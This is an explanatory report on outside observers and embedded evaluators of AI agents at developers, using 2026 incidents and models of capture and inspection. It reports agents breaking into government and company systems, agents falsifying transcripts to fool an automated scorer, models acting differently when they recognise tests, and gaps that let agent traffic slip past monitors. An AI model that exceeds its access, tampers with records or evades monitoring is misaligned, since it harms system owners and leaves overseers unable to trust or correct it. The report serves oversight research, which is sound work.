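# Third-party observers of deployed AI agents: what they can see, how their findings travel, and how they are captured

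## Why those responsible for AI agents cannot see all they do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on real systems, such as by browsing websites, running code, sending messages or placing orders. Companies run agents where the people responsible for them cannot easily watch, including on internal company systems, in customers' offices and on other people's servers. A third-party observer is an outside person or body that watches agents where they act and reports on what they do. Nuclear power, banking and meat production have long had on-site inspectors, but AI companies admitted their first in March 2026.

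On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent inside OpenAI was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, where staff found the message the next day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out this sequence from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament. Its timeline doesn't record anyone in Australia noticing the intrusion in the twelve weeks before the email.

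A principal is a party on whose behalf others act and who wants to know how they behave. OpenAI is a principal with respect to its agent, and so is a client who hires one. The public is a principal with respect to OpenAI in a looser sense, because it bears the consequences and has a claim to know. From mid-August to 10 September, OpenAI knew what its agent had done and Australia did not. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that the watched party knows things about its conduct that the principal does not. The position was worse before OpenAI's review, when the breach was part of an oversight gap, which consists of behaviour that matters but that nobody who reports to any principal has seen.

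### Why sending the logs is not enough

AI agents, like other software, leave logs, and sending those logs to whoever wants to know what the agents did can help, but only if someone reads them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, but it did so late, in a retrospective review spanning billions of agent runs.

Some agent activity never reaches the people or programs meant to check it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, placed a staff member with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for three weeks to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. The tester found a flaw that could miscategorise agent traffic, so that monitoring would probably miss it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thought the flaw very hard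 to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone who only read the logs would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Even a complete record of what an agent did can be hard to interpret from outside the organization where it happened. OpenAI's models also queried the reporting system of a health agency in the state of Victoria, using an access key that they had found exposed. OpenAI's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays at length, does not settle whether this was a break-in, because the answer depends on the agency's own access policies. A developer's internal records can be hard to interpret for the same reason. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had to ask the company how it had put together the datasets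 they were reading, and then ask for a fuller set of transcripts.

Developers also cannot fully see what their agents do to systems they do not own. A developer's transcript holds the commands that an agent sent and the replies that came back, but the server's owner has to establish what those commands did to the server. Services Australia took until 15 September, with specialist help, to confirm that the vulnerability was real. Agents also got into other organisations' systems outside Australia in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during tests.

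Finally, the host decides what to pass on. The host is the organisation in whose systems or premises an observer works, often the developer. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But OpenAI's public statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The most likely explanation is the innocent one that the review had progressed in the meantime. Still, the agency had to begin its work from an email that was wrong on this point.

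European law does not close this gap either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing information asymmetries between the firm that makes a model, the firm that builds a product on it and the organisation that uses the product. The European Union's AI Act relies on disclosure by providers, who cannot disclose what they have not seen. *Regulating AI Agents* finds this reliance inadequate when responsibility is divided among so many parties.

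### Two watched parties

An observer at an AI company watches both the agent and the organisation that runs it. These two tasks create very different incentives, but they are easily confused because the evidence is often the same.

When METR tells Anthropic about the monitoring flaw it found, Anthropic benefits because its engineers can fix the flaw before an agent gets past the monitoring. Developers have good reason to want such news, because incidents are expensive. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An observer who tells a developer about the developer's own agent does roughly the work of a security consultant, so the developer has every reason to give the observer access and hope that the work is thorough.

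If the same finding were made public, it would be news about a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues imagine a harsher case, in which evaluators discover that a monitoring system the developer had publicly vouched for missed unauthorised agent activity. Publishing that finding would carry reputational and legal risks. They cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's forensic report on a breach there. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid these risks by refusing to let observers in.

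Charnock and colleagues mention, as one possible remedy, exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. These clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part. They would also tend to suppress the reports that the public has most reason to want, and readers of the published reports would not know how many others were withheld.

When OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August, the finding taught it something about a model and helped it work out what else had gone wrong. Telling the Australian government, which it did about four weeks later, meant admitting to the breach. The delay may not have been calculated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company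 had learnt to inform others "even with partial information". This suggests that staff had wanted the full picture first. But during those four weeks, the Australian government could not have told whether the company was being careful or protecting itself.

The interests of developers and the public overlap. A developer with good safeguards gains when a credible outsider confirms them, and gains more if readers know that the outsider was free to say the opposite. But a developer has no reason to want an unfavourable verdict published, and it controls most of the conditions under which anyone could reach one. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. The public therefore needs findings from observers whom the developer admits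 and sometimes pays. An observer who works for long under those conditions may come to see things as the host does. Capture is a lasting tilt of the observer's work towards the interests of the party observed, and it does not require corrupt intent.

### Who counts as a third-party observer

On the strict definition, a third-party observer belongs neither to the host nor to the principal. The AI Evaluator Forum made this more specific in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of September 2026 with more than 100 signatories. It asked that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluating organisation, that the organisation have no other significant business with them, and that it accept no reward that depends on its findings. Real arrangements already strain these conditions. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, a third-party observer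 who works inside an AI company with access to its systems, staff and documents. The two firms already ran a joint business group.

A developer's own monitoring staff fall outside the definition of third-party observers, though they see far more than any outsider. After the June breaches, OpenAI set up real-time alarms on models in training, which let it warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. No outside team could read that many transcripts in a reasonable time. METR and Redwood, for example, had six days on site at OpenAI. But the legislators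 had no way to check Orr's statement, and an outside observer who had examined even a modest sample of Anthropic's review could have given them one.

Automated monitors are software, in some cases another AI model, that scans an agent's activity and flags apparent problems. They are part of the developer's equipment, so an observer examines whether they cover the activity that matters, whether they flag harmful behaviour reliably, and whether a person then looks at the flags. Observers use similar tools themselves, with mixed results. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the METR and Redwood team handed much of its reading at OpenAI to AI agents and reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

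Newcomers are most likely to confuse third-party observers with the outside testers who examine a model before its release. These testers are also independent, and until 2026 they did most of the outside evaluation of advanced AI. The developer typically gives them a version of the model through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to the model and receive its answers. They set the model tasks and report what it can do or will agree to do, but they do not see the company's agents at work.

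Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is insufficient. A company may use a model internally long before anyone outside tests it. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around the model as on the model itself. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The Medicare breach still supports that conclusion, because the model involved was experimental, ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products and was never meant for release, so a check at the point of release would not have covered it.

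OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's production setup. A tester who saw the agents only in that setup would have badly underestimated what they did in the internal one. In principle, a developer could recreate its internal environment for a remote tester, but Charnock and colleagues doubt that the tester could verify the copy, because the original changes constantly.

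### Three positions for an observer

Observers can stand in three places, and what they miss depends on which.

An evaluator embedded in a developer is close to the agents' records, the training process and the engineers who can explain both, but it depends on that developer. Under their November 2026 arrangements, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

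An observer at the organisation using an agent can see how it copes with real customers and colleagues. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a small office vending business. An improved version did much better than its predecessor in Anthropic's own offices. But Gardhouse and colleagues recount that at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Users there could easily manipulate it. The newspaper's staff were not strictly third parties, because they were also the system's customers and hosts, but they saw weaknesses that the trial at Anthropic had not revealed. They could not see how Anthropic had trained the model or whether it was making the same mistakes elsewhere.

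People at the affected site can inspect the damage directly, even if they have no relationship with the developer. Services Australia, for example, could examine its own server without anyone's permission. But people in this position usually don't know whether an agent was involved or, if one was, whose it was and what task it had.

### Five steps from conduct to consequence

Any observer's finding has to pass through five steps before it makes a difference. The finding about the Medicare breach passed through all five, slowly. OpenAI's own staff were the observers, so the case shows the steps without the added difficulty of getting an outsider access.

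| Step | What has to happen | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Someone is able to examine the activity | OpenAI held records of its agents' runs in June |
| Recognition | Someone notices that the activity matters | OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after the breach |
| Report | The finding leaves the hands of whoever made it | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later |
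| Receipt | A person able to act on the finding reads it | Staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
| Action | Someone checks the finding and responds | Repair work had begun by 14 September, and staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September |

For most of the 88 days between the breach and its confirmation, OpenAI had the evidence but had not understood it. The report took another month. The neglected inbox added only a day and a half, but news then spread slowly within the government, and the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear of it until nine days after the email.

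The steps form a chain, so strength at one does not make up for failure at another. An embedded evaluator with excellent access achieves little if the host can remove the finding from the report, and a frank report achieves little if nobody reads it. Even reaching the right person may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about developing AI, and the voluntary commitments of autumn 2026 do not oblige a developer to change course when an observer finds something wrong.

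## How much an observer's report is worth

The chance that a problem with an AI agent leads anyone to act is the product of the chances of the five steps: access, recognition, report, receipt and action. Each chance is conditional, which means that it applies only to cases that got through the steps before it. With a vertical bar for "given", the chain is:

P(problem leads to action) = P(access) × P(recognition | access) × P(report | recognition) × P(receipt | report) × P(action | receipt)

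In an invented example, 1,000 problems arise at a developer that has an embedded evaluator. The evaluator can examine 800 of them (80%) and recognises 560 of those (70%). The contract lets the developer block most bad news, so the evaluator reports only 28 of the problems it recognises (5%). The right person reads about 25 of the reports (90%) and acts on about 20 of those (80%). About 2% of the problems therefore lead to action, although four of the five steps succeed at least 70% of the time.

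| Improvement | Problems per 1,000 that lead to action |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Access rises from 80% to 100% | 25 |
| Recognition rises from 70% to 100% | 29 |
| Access and recognition both rise to 100% | 36 |
| Reporting rises from 5% to 50% | 202 |

A flawless evaluator with complete access would add 16 cases per 1,000, while a contract that allowed half of the findings to be released would add 182 without improving the evaluator. Doubling the success rate of any step doubles the result, but a rate that is already 80% cannot double.

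An average release rate can hide a rate close to zero for serious findings. Suppose an evaluator makes 900 minor findings and 100 serious ones, and the host allows the release of 95% of the minor ones and 5% of the serious ones. The evaluator could truthfully claim that 86% of its findings were released. The chain therefore has to use the rate for the kind of problem the principal cares about.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls (access) and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time (recognition). The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The paper concludes that better detection and better targeting matter more than extra auditors. In its example, however, perfect detection would raise the single-audit chance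 only to 40%, while inspecting 16 controls would raise it to 64%. The paper also argues that automated checks are very cheap, and its advice depends on that being true.

The three-year figure assumes that the auditor picks a fresh sample each time. If the auditor looks at the same eight controls every year, the chance never passes 40%, because the auditor never checks the other twelve. A host that chooses what the observer sees could easily cause this, even unintentionally.

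### Why capture spoils an all-clear

The chain describes what happens when a problem exists, but a principal reading a report doesn't know whether one does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far the report should change their mind.

Suppose that 20% of deployments of AI agents have a serious problem. An honest observer detects a problem 70% of the time when there is one, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there isn't. These numbers are invented too. Among 1,000 deployments, 200 have a problem, of which the observer catches 140 and misses 60. Of the 800 sound deployments, the observer clears 760 and wrongly raises an alarm about 40. So the observer gives 820 all-clears, and 60 of them are wrong:

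P(problem | all-clear) = 60 / (60 + 760) ≈ 7%

An alarm is right in 140 cases out of 180, so it raises the chance of a problem from 20% to about 78%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the observer is captured and gives an all-clear whatever they find. Across the 1,000 deployments, the expected number of missed problems rises from 60 to 130, and the expected number of sound deployments cleared rises from 760 to 780. The chance of a problem after an all-clear is now 14% (130 out of 910). The chance of a problem after an alarm is still 78%, because in this model only an honest observer raises one.

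| Chance that the observer is captured | Chance of a problem after an all-clear | Chance of a problem after an alarm | Inspections that end in an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 78% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% | 78% | 9% |
| 90% | 19% | 78% | 2% |
| 100% | 20% | No alarms occur | 0% |

This kind of capture makes an observer's reassurances less reliable, but the principal should believe its alarms as much as before. Capture does most of its harm by making alarms rarer. At a 50% chance of capture, the principal will hear about 70 of the 200 problems instead of 140.

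A long run of all-clears is evidence that the observer is captured. If the observer clears ten unrelated deployments in a row, the chance of capture rises from 50% to about 88%, because an honest observer would do so only about 14% of the time. The run could also mean that serious problems are rarer than the principal assumed, and the principal can't tell which explanation is right from the reports alone. A single alarm would show that the observer is not captured in this sense, and the principal could then give that observer's next all-clear its full weight.

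These results hold only if captured observers never exaggerate and are as likely to suppress a true alarm as a false one. Neither condition is safe to assume. Some observers gain from exaggeration, for example by selling repairs, helping a competitor they work for or attracting attention. If there is a 50% chance that the observer always raises an alarm, an alarm raises the chance of a problem only from 20% to 29%. An all-clear from the same observer is fully credible and lowers it to 7%. A principal who thinks honesty, capture and exaggeration are equally likely learns little either way, since an all-clear lowers the chance to 14% and an alarm raises it to 29%.

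Capture can also make alarms less reliable. If an observer passes on every false alarm but drops half of the well-founded ones, because those embarrass the host most, the chance that a reported alarm reflects a real problem falls from 78% to 64%.

I still think alarms survive doubts about the observer better than all-clears do, for a reason outside the arithmetic.

An observer who raises an alarm can usually point to something others can check, such as a transcript or a server flaw. Services Australia, for instance, could confirm the Medicare flaw for itself. An all-clear is a claim that something is absent, and others would have to repeat much of the inspection to check it.

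### When another report adds anything

Economists have asked a similar question about contracts, where an employer who can't watch the work directly has to decide which evidence should affect pay. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives the example of a repairman whose employer sees only how long a machine runs before it breaks. The machine may fail because of a part he looks after or one beyond his control. If the employer can find out which part failed, both sides can do better, because the repairman bears less of the risk of bad luck.

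Let *a* be the conduct that the principal can't see, *x* the outcome that the principal already sees, and *y* a further signal. Write f(x, y; a) for the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together when the conduct is *a*. Holmström proved that *y* is worthless exactly when this probability splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = h(x; a) × g(x, y)

Conduct appears only in *h*, which doesn't contain *y*, so once the principal knows *x*, *y* adds no information about conduct. If the probability doesn't split in this way, *y* has some value. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), uses burglary insurance to illustrate the case where *y* has no value. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it does, the size of the loss reveals nothing more about the precautions.

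For an observer of AI agents, *x* might be the developer's account of an incident and *y* the observer's report. An observer who only repeats the developer's account fails the test, and so does one who gives an all-clear whatever happened. An observer with a 50% chance of being captured passes, because their reports still vary with the developer's conduct. The same test applies to a second observer. Someone who reads the same transcripts with the same tools and makes the same mistakes as the first observer adds nothing. The owner of an affected server can add a good deal, because the developer's transcripts don't fully show what happened on that server.

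Holmström concludes that even "the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides, which suggests that weak observers can be useful. But this holds only when the signal costs nothing to obtain and use, and his theorem doesn't measure how much a signal is worth. He suggests saving money by investigating only when the outcome is bad enough, or by checking at random. Investigating only after bad outcomes would work poorly for breaches like the one at Medicare, where the victim had apparently noticed nothing.

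Holmström's model also assumes that both parties see the signal and agree on how likely each result is under each kind of conduct. A signal can't have negative value in such models, because the principal is free to ignore it (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*). But a real principal may not know when to ignore it. A principal who mistakes a wholly captured observer for an honest one will put the chance of a problem at 7% when it is still 20%, and so may relax other safeguards.

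Chaigneau and his co-authors also show that a signal can be informative about the wrong kind of misconduct. In their example, an employee can work on a project within the firm's expertise, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project. Records of hours in the office reveal shirking. If the employee is tempted by the pet project instead, those records are useless, and the firm needs to audit what the employee is working on. Similarly, checking that a developer's monitoring software is switched on achieves little if the developer is tempted to ignore what it flags.

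### How the chance of observation changes conduct

In his lecture, Holmström points out an oddity in his model. The principal designs a contract that makes good conduct worthwhile, and so already knows that the employee will behave well. Yet the contract rewards and penalises as though the principal were inferring conduct from the evidence. The signal is valuable because it changes what the employee does, even though the principal learns nothing surprising from it.

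Inspection games model this effect directly, using mathematics to describe an inspector with limited resources and a party with a reason to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces their use from arms control in the 1960s to auditing and environmental surveillance.

Suppose that a company saves $2 million by skipping a safeguard, and loses $20 million if someone discovers this and acts on it. If *k* is the saving, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of discovery and action, a company that cares only about money complies when:

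k < p × L

Here *p* must exceed 10%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the same condition but splits the loss into a penalty and a further loss.

*p* is the product of the probabilities at every step in the chain, and an observer's skill is only part of it. In the earlier example, *p* is 2%, so the company expects to lose $400,000 and skips the safeguard. Perfect access would raise *p* to 2.5%, which would not change the decision. Releasing half of the findings instead would raise *p* to 20%, so the expected loss would be $4 million and the company would comply.

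The timing of discovery also matters. The condition above assumes the company keeps its $2 million even if it is caught. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a party that misreports gains only if its proposal passes the check. Ignoring differences in the cost of preparing reports, misreporting then stops paying once *p* reaches k / (k + L). With a $20 million loss, this lowers the threshold only from 10% to about 9%. With a $2 million loss, a company that keeps its gains gains nothing by complying even if discovery is certain, while one that forfeits them is better off complying once *p* exceeds 50%. Where penalties are weak, as they are under voluntary commitments, an observer who finds a problem before a launch can therefore deter much more than one who finds it afterwards.

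So far *p* has been fixed, but an inspector also decides whether to look. Suppose that an inspection costs the inspector 1 unit of effort, that catching a violation is worth 5 units to the inspector, and that an inspection always finds a violation. The payoffs are:

| | Inspector looks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company −$2m; inspector −1 | Company −$2m; inspector 0 |
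| Company skips the safeguard | Company −$20m; inspector +4 | Company 0; inspector 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the company always complies, the inspector has no reason to look, and if the inspector never looks, the company has no reason to comply. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the inspector looks 10% of the time and the company skips the safeguard 20% of the time.

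Doubling the company's loss to $40 million halves the inspection rate to 5% but leaves the violation rate at 20%. The violation rate depends only on the inspector's cost of inspecting and gain from catching a violation. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for two AI models, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. Heavier penalties for the solver reduce the auditor's incentive to audit.

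The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out rewards that depend on findings, which would encourage exaggeration. But in this game, an observer who gains nothing from catching a violation has no reason to look. One solution is for the observer to commit in advance to inspecting at a fixed rate. If the company knows that the observer will inspect 11% of the time whatever happens, it does best to comply always. Every inspection then finds no violations, and a captured observer would report the same result.

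Inspection games tend to assume well-informed inspectors. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether AI operators have removed the influence of particular data from a trained model. It assumes that the auditor knows the model's relevant characteristics, for example from official registries. An observer who depends on the host for that information would find it harder to choose the right level of inspection.

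### Why deterrence fits companies better than models

A company can respond to a threat of discovery because it has money and a reputation to lose, lasts long enough to lose them, and has managers who can weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm from being caught. Managers do this imperfectly, but they do face that choice.

The AI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, by contrast, lost nothing when OpenAI's staff found out. Such a finding changes later agents only if the developer retrains the model or tightens the controls around it. When Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized", they mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model consciously reasons about rewards. In their experiments with a small language model, adjusting the rewards during training reduced hallucinations on programming tests by as much as 52%. This is evidence that penalties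 applied in training can work, but it doesn't show that an agent will behave well because it expects an observer.

An agent that expects its work to be checked may tamper with the evidence instead of being deterred. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, so many looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering, and about 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Where the agents explained their reasoning, they were trying to fool the scorer and not a human reader, but a human observer would have relied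 on the same transcripts.

Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, builds a mathematical model of this incident in which belief in a check encourages the attack. An agent's gain from attacking is its belief that someone will check how it got the answer, multiplied by how far it can alter the record, minus the danger it perceives in attacking. No agent attacks unless that belief exceeds a threshold:

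threshold = danger / (danger + power to alter the record)

Here "power to alter the record" combines what one attacker can do alone with what the group can do together. If the danger is 1 and the power is 3, in arbitrary units, the threshold is 25%. Reducing the power to 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and reducing it to zero raises it to 100%. At 100%, no agent attacks, however strongly it expects a check. Perceived danger still deters agents, as it does a company. Graber fitted the model to a single incident and says that one example can't establish that the approach works in general. Still, the model gives observers of agents a reason to put records where the agents can't reach them before announcing that anyone will read them.

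## What evaluators inside an AI company can examine

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test whether agents can alter the records of their own conduct, because this requires testing the systems that hold those records. In an embedded assessment, the developer gives an outside evaluator roughly the same access as an employee who does similar risk work. The evaluator could work remotely, but Charnock and colleagues expect more from evaluators who come to the office, because people on site pick up more context, can question engineers as problems arise and can handle sensitive material under tighter security.

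### How an embedded assessment works

The developer and the evaluator first agree on a scope. Charnock and colleagues recommend that it include at least how internal agents are monitored, the controls on what those agents can reach, and the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Evaluators can't predict everything they will need, so a rigid scope may stop them from following up what they find. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that the developer provide any further information evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain.

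Next, the developer vets the evaluators and gives them company devices and a place to work. Some other industries have stricter arrangements than a typical office. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for example, the bank must provide a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. Such precautions let a company show outsiders things it would not send over the internet. They also protect against attacks on the evaluators. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

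The evaluators then gather evidence from the company's infrastructure, its staff and its documents.

Access to infrastructure lets evaluators test a safeguard instead of relying on a description of it. They can send harmless agent traffic through the live monitoring system to see whether the monitor detects it, and check whether a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running agents, contains them. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. A remote tester who knew only the percentage would have had little reason to worry about the remaining traffic, which turned out to include some of the most dangerous activity in the company.

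Deeper access also helps with models that recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was being evaluated, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A tester who could only send requests and read answers would have seen only the lower rate. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

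Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough either, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Companies could offer some of this access remotely, but that would expose very sensitive connections to the internet.

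Staff can explain why a safeguard works as it does, where engineers have made exceptions and which alarms people have learned to ignore. They may also tell a visiting evaluator about concerns they have not raised with management. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". A remote tester can also ask for interviews, but arranging them takes longer, especially on sensitive subjects.

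Evaluators can use company documents to learn what happened before they arrived. Anthropic has disclosed, for instance, that in 8% of training episodes a configuration error made a model's rewards depend partly on its private working notes. Such an error could teach a model to make its notes less revealing. Someone testing the finished model would then see harmless-looking notes and no sign that training had affected them.

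Evaluators can also compare internal documents with what the company has told the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

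Evaluators have to check these sources against one another because each can mislead. A written policy may describe controls that engineers no longer apply, staff may be wrong about systems they didn't build, and a technical test covers only what the evaluator thought to test. For example, Anthropic says only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. An evaluator could read the rule for deciding which agents are sandboxed, ask engineers about exceptions, and look at what the unsandboxed agents can access.

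METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic shows how much the choice of source can matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Scores on Anthropic's benchmark index were growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. These figures measure different things, and faster work on individual tasks doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. But an evaluator with only the staff's answers could easily have concluded that progress was several times faster than the benchmarks suggested.

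### How long evaluators stay and when they come

A visit of fixed length is the easiest to arrange, but the evaluator may have to leave just after finding something interesting. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was planned for two days on site and took six. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, so the extra time depended on the company they were investigating. A flexible end date, agreed in advance, would have let them stay longer without relying on those invitations.

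Periodic visits let evaluators check whether earlier fixes have lasted. But the company may change its monitoring several times between visits, and it can prepare for them if it knows the dates. Event-triggered visits let evaluators focus on an incident or a major change, but somebody has to notice the event first, so such visits would not have helped during the weeks when nobody had recognised the Medicare breach.

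If evaluators can arrive unannounced, the company has a reason to behave well all the time. Evaluators need permanent access for this, because applying for a laptop and a building pass before a visit would alert the company. Companies can reasonably worry about disruption, but an evaluator who already has access to the systems could make many checks without interrupting anyone.

Charnock and colleagues favour continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. Evaluators who are already there can follow changes as they happen and choose when to look at something. They will also know the systems when an incident occurs, which should save days of preparation. But continuous presence needs the most people and gives evaluators the most time to grow close to their hosts. Where it isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits of flexible length,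 with follow-ups after incidents, only as an interim measure.

### What evaluators did in 2026

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR could therefore compare the companies, which an evaluator at a single company can't do. It found, for example, that they differed in how thoroughly they tracked internal use of computing power, which an agent would need to operate without permission.

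The engagements that followed were narrower and went deeper:

| Engagement | People and time | What they could examine | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person for three weeks | Part of the internal agent monitoring | New vulnerabilities, including gaps in coverage |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, July and August | Three people for six days on site | Agents' transcripts and messages | An account of how the agents behaved and cooperated |
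| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July to 11 August | Two people for three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff | New vulnerabilities, including gaps in coverage |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | About two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks | Internal measurements, documents and about 15 interviews | Capabilities improving about twice as fast as before |

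The March exercise showed that a single outsider could find gaps that the company had missed, but METR's account does not mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised a flag. Anthropic says that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. Even a monitor that detects every harmful action cannot prevent the damage if a later filter discards its flags or a reviewer reads them too late.

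The Hugging Face investigation was the most constrained of the four, even though the researchers worked in OpenAI's offices. They could not question the model or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board. The transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity because some environments had reset and some runs had ended early.

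The AI agents that did much of the three researchers' reading cost roughly $400,000 in model usage. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigation still revealed a great deal about the attack, but its findings about how often particular behaviour occurred are less reliable than its findings about individual transcripts that a person read.

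METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, published on 22 October, let outsiders examine much more. According to the broadcaster CNA, each organisation sent one researcher, OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it issued never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including gaps in monitoring coverage. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

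OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this, so outsiders have only the company's word for it. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the vulnerabilities existed, because OpenAI accepted the findings. The review also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring during the testing, so by October the summary described a system that had changed.

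Evaluators found gaps at two companies within three weeks, with one person assigned to Anthropic and two to OpenAI. This suggests that safeguards no outsider has tested may have flaws that are fairly easy to find. It is weak evidence of how many flaws remained when the evaluators left.

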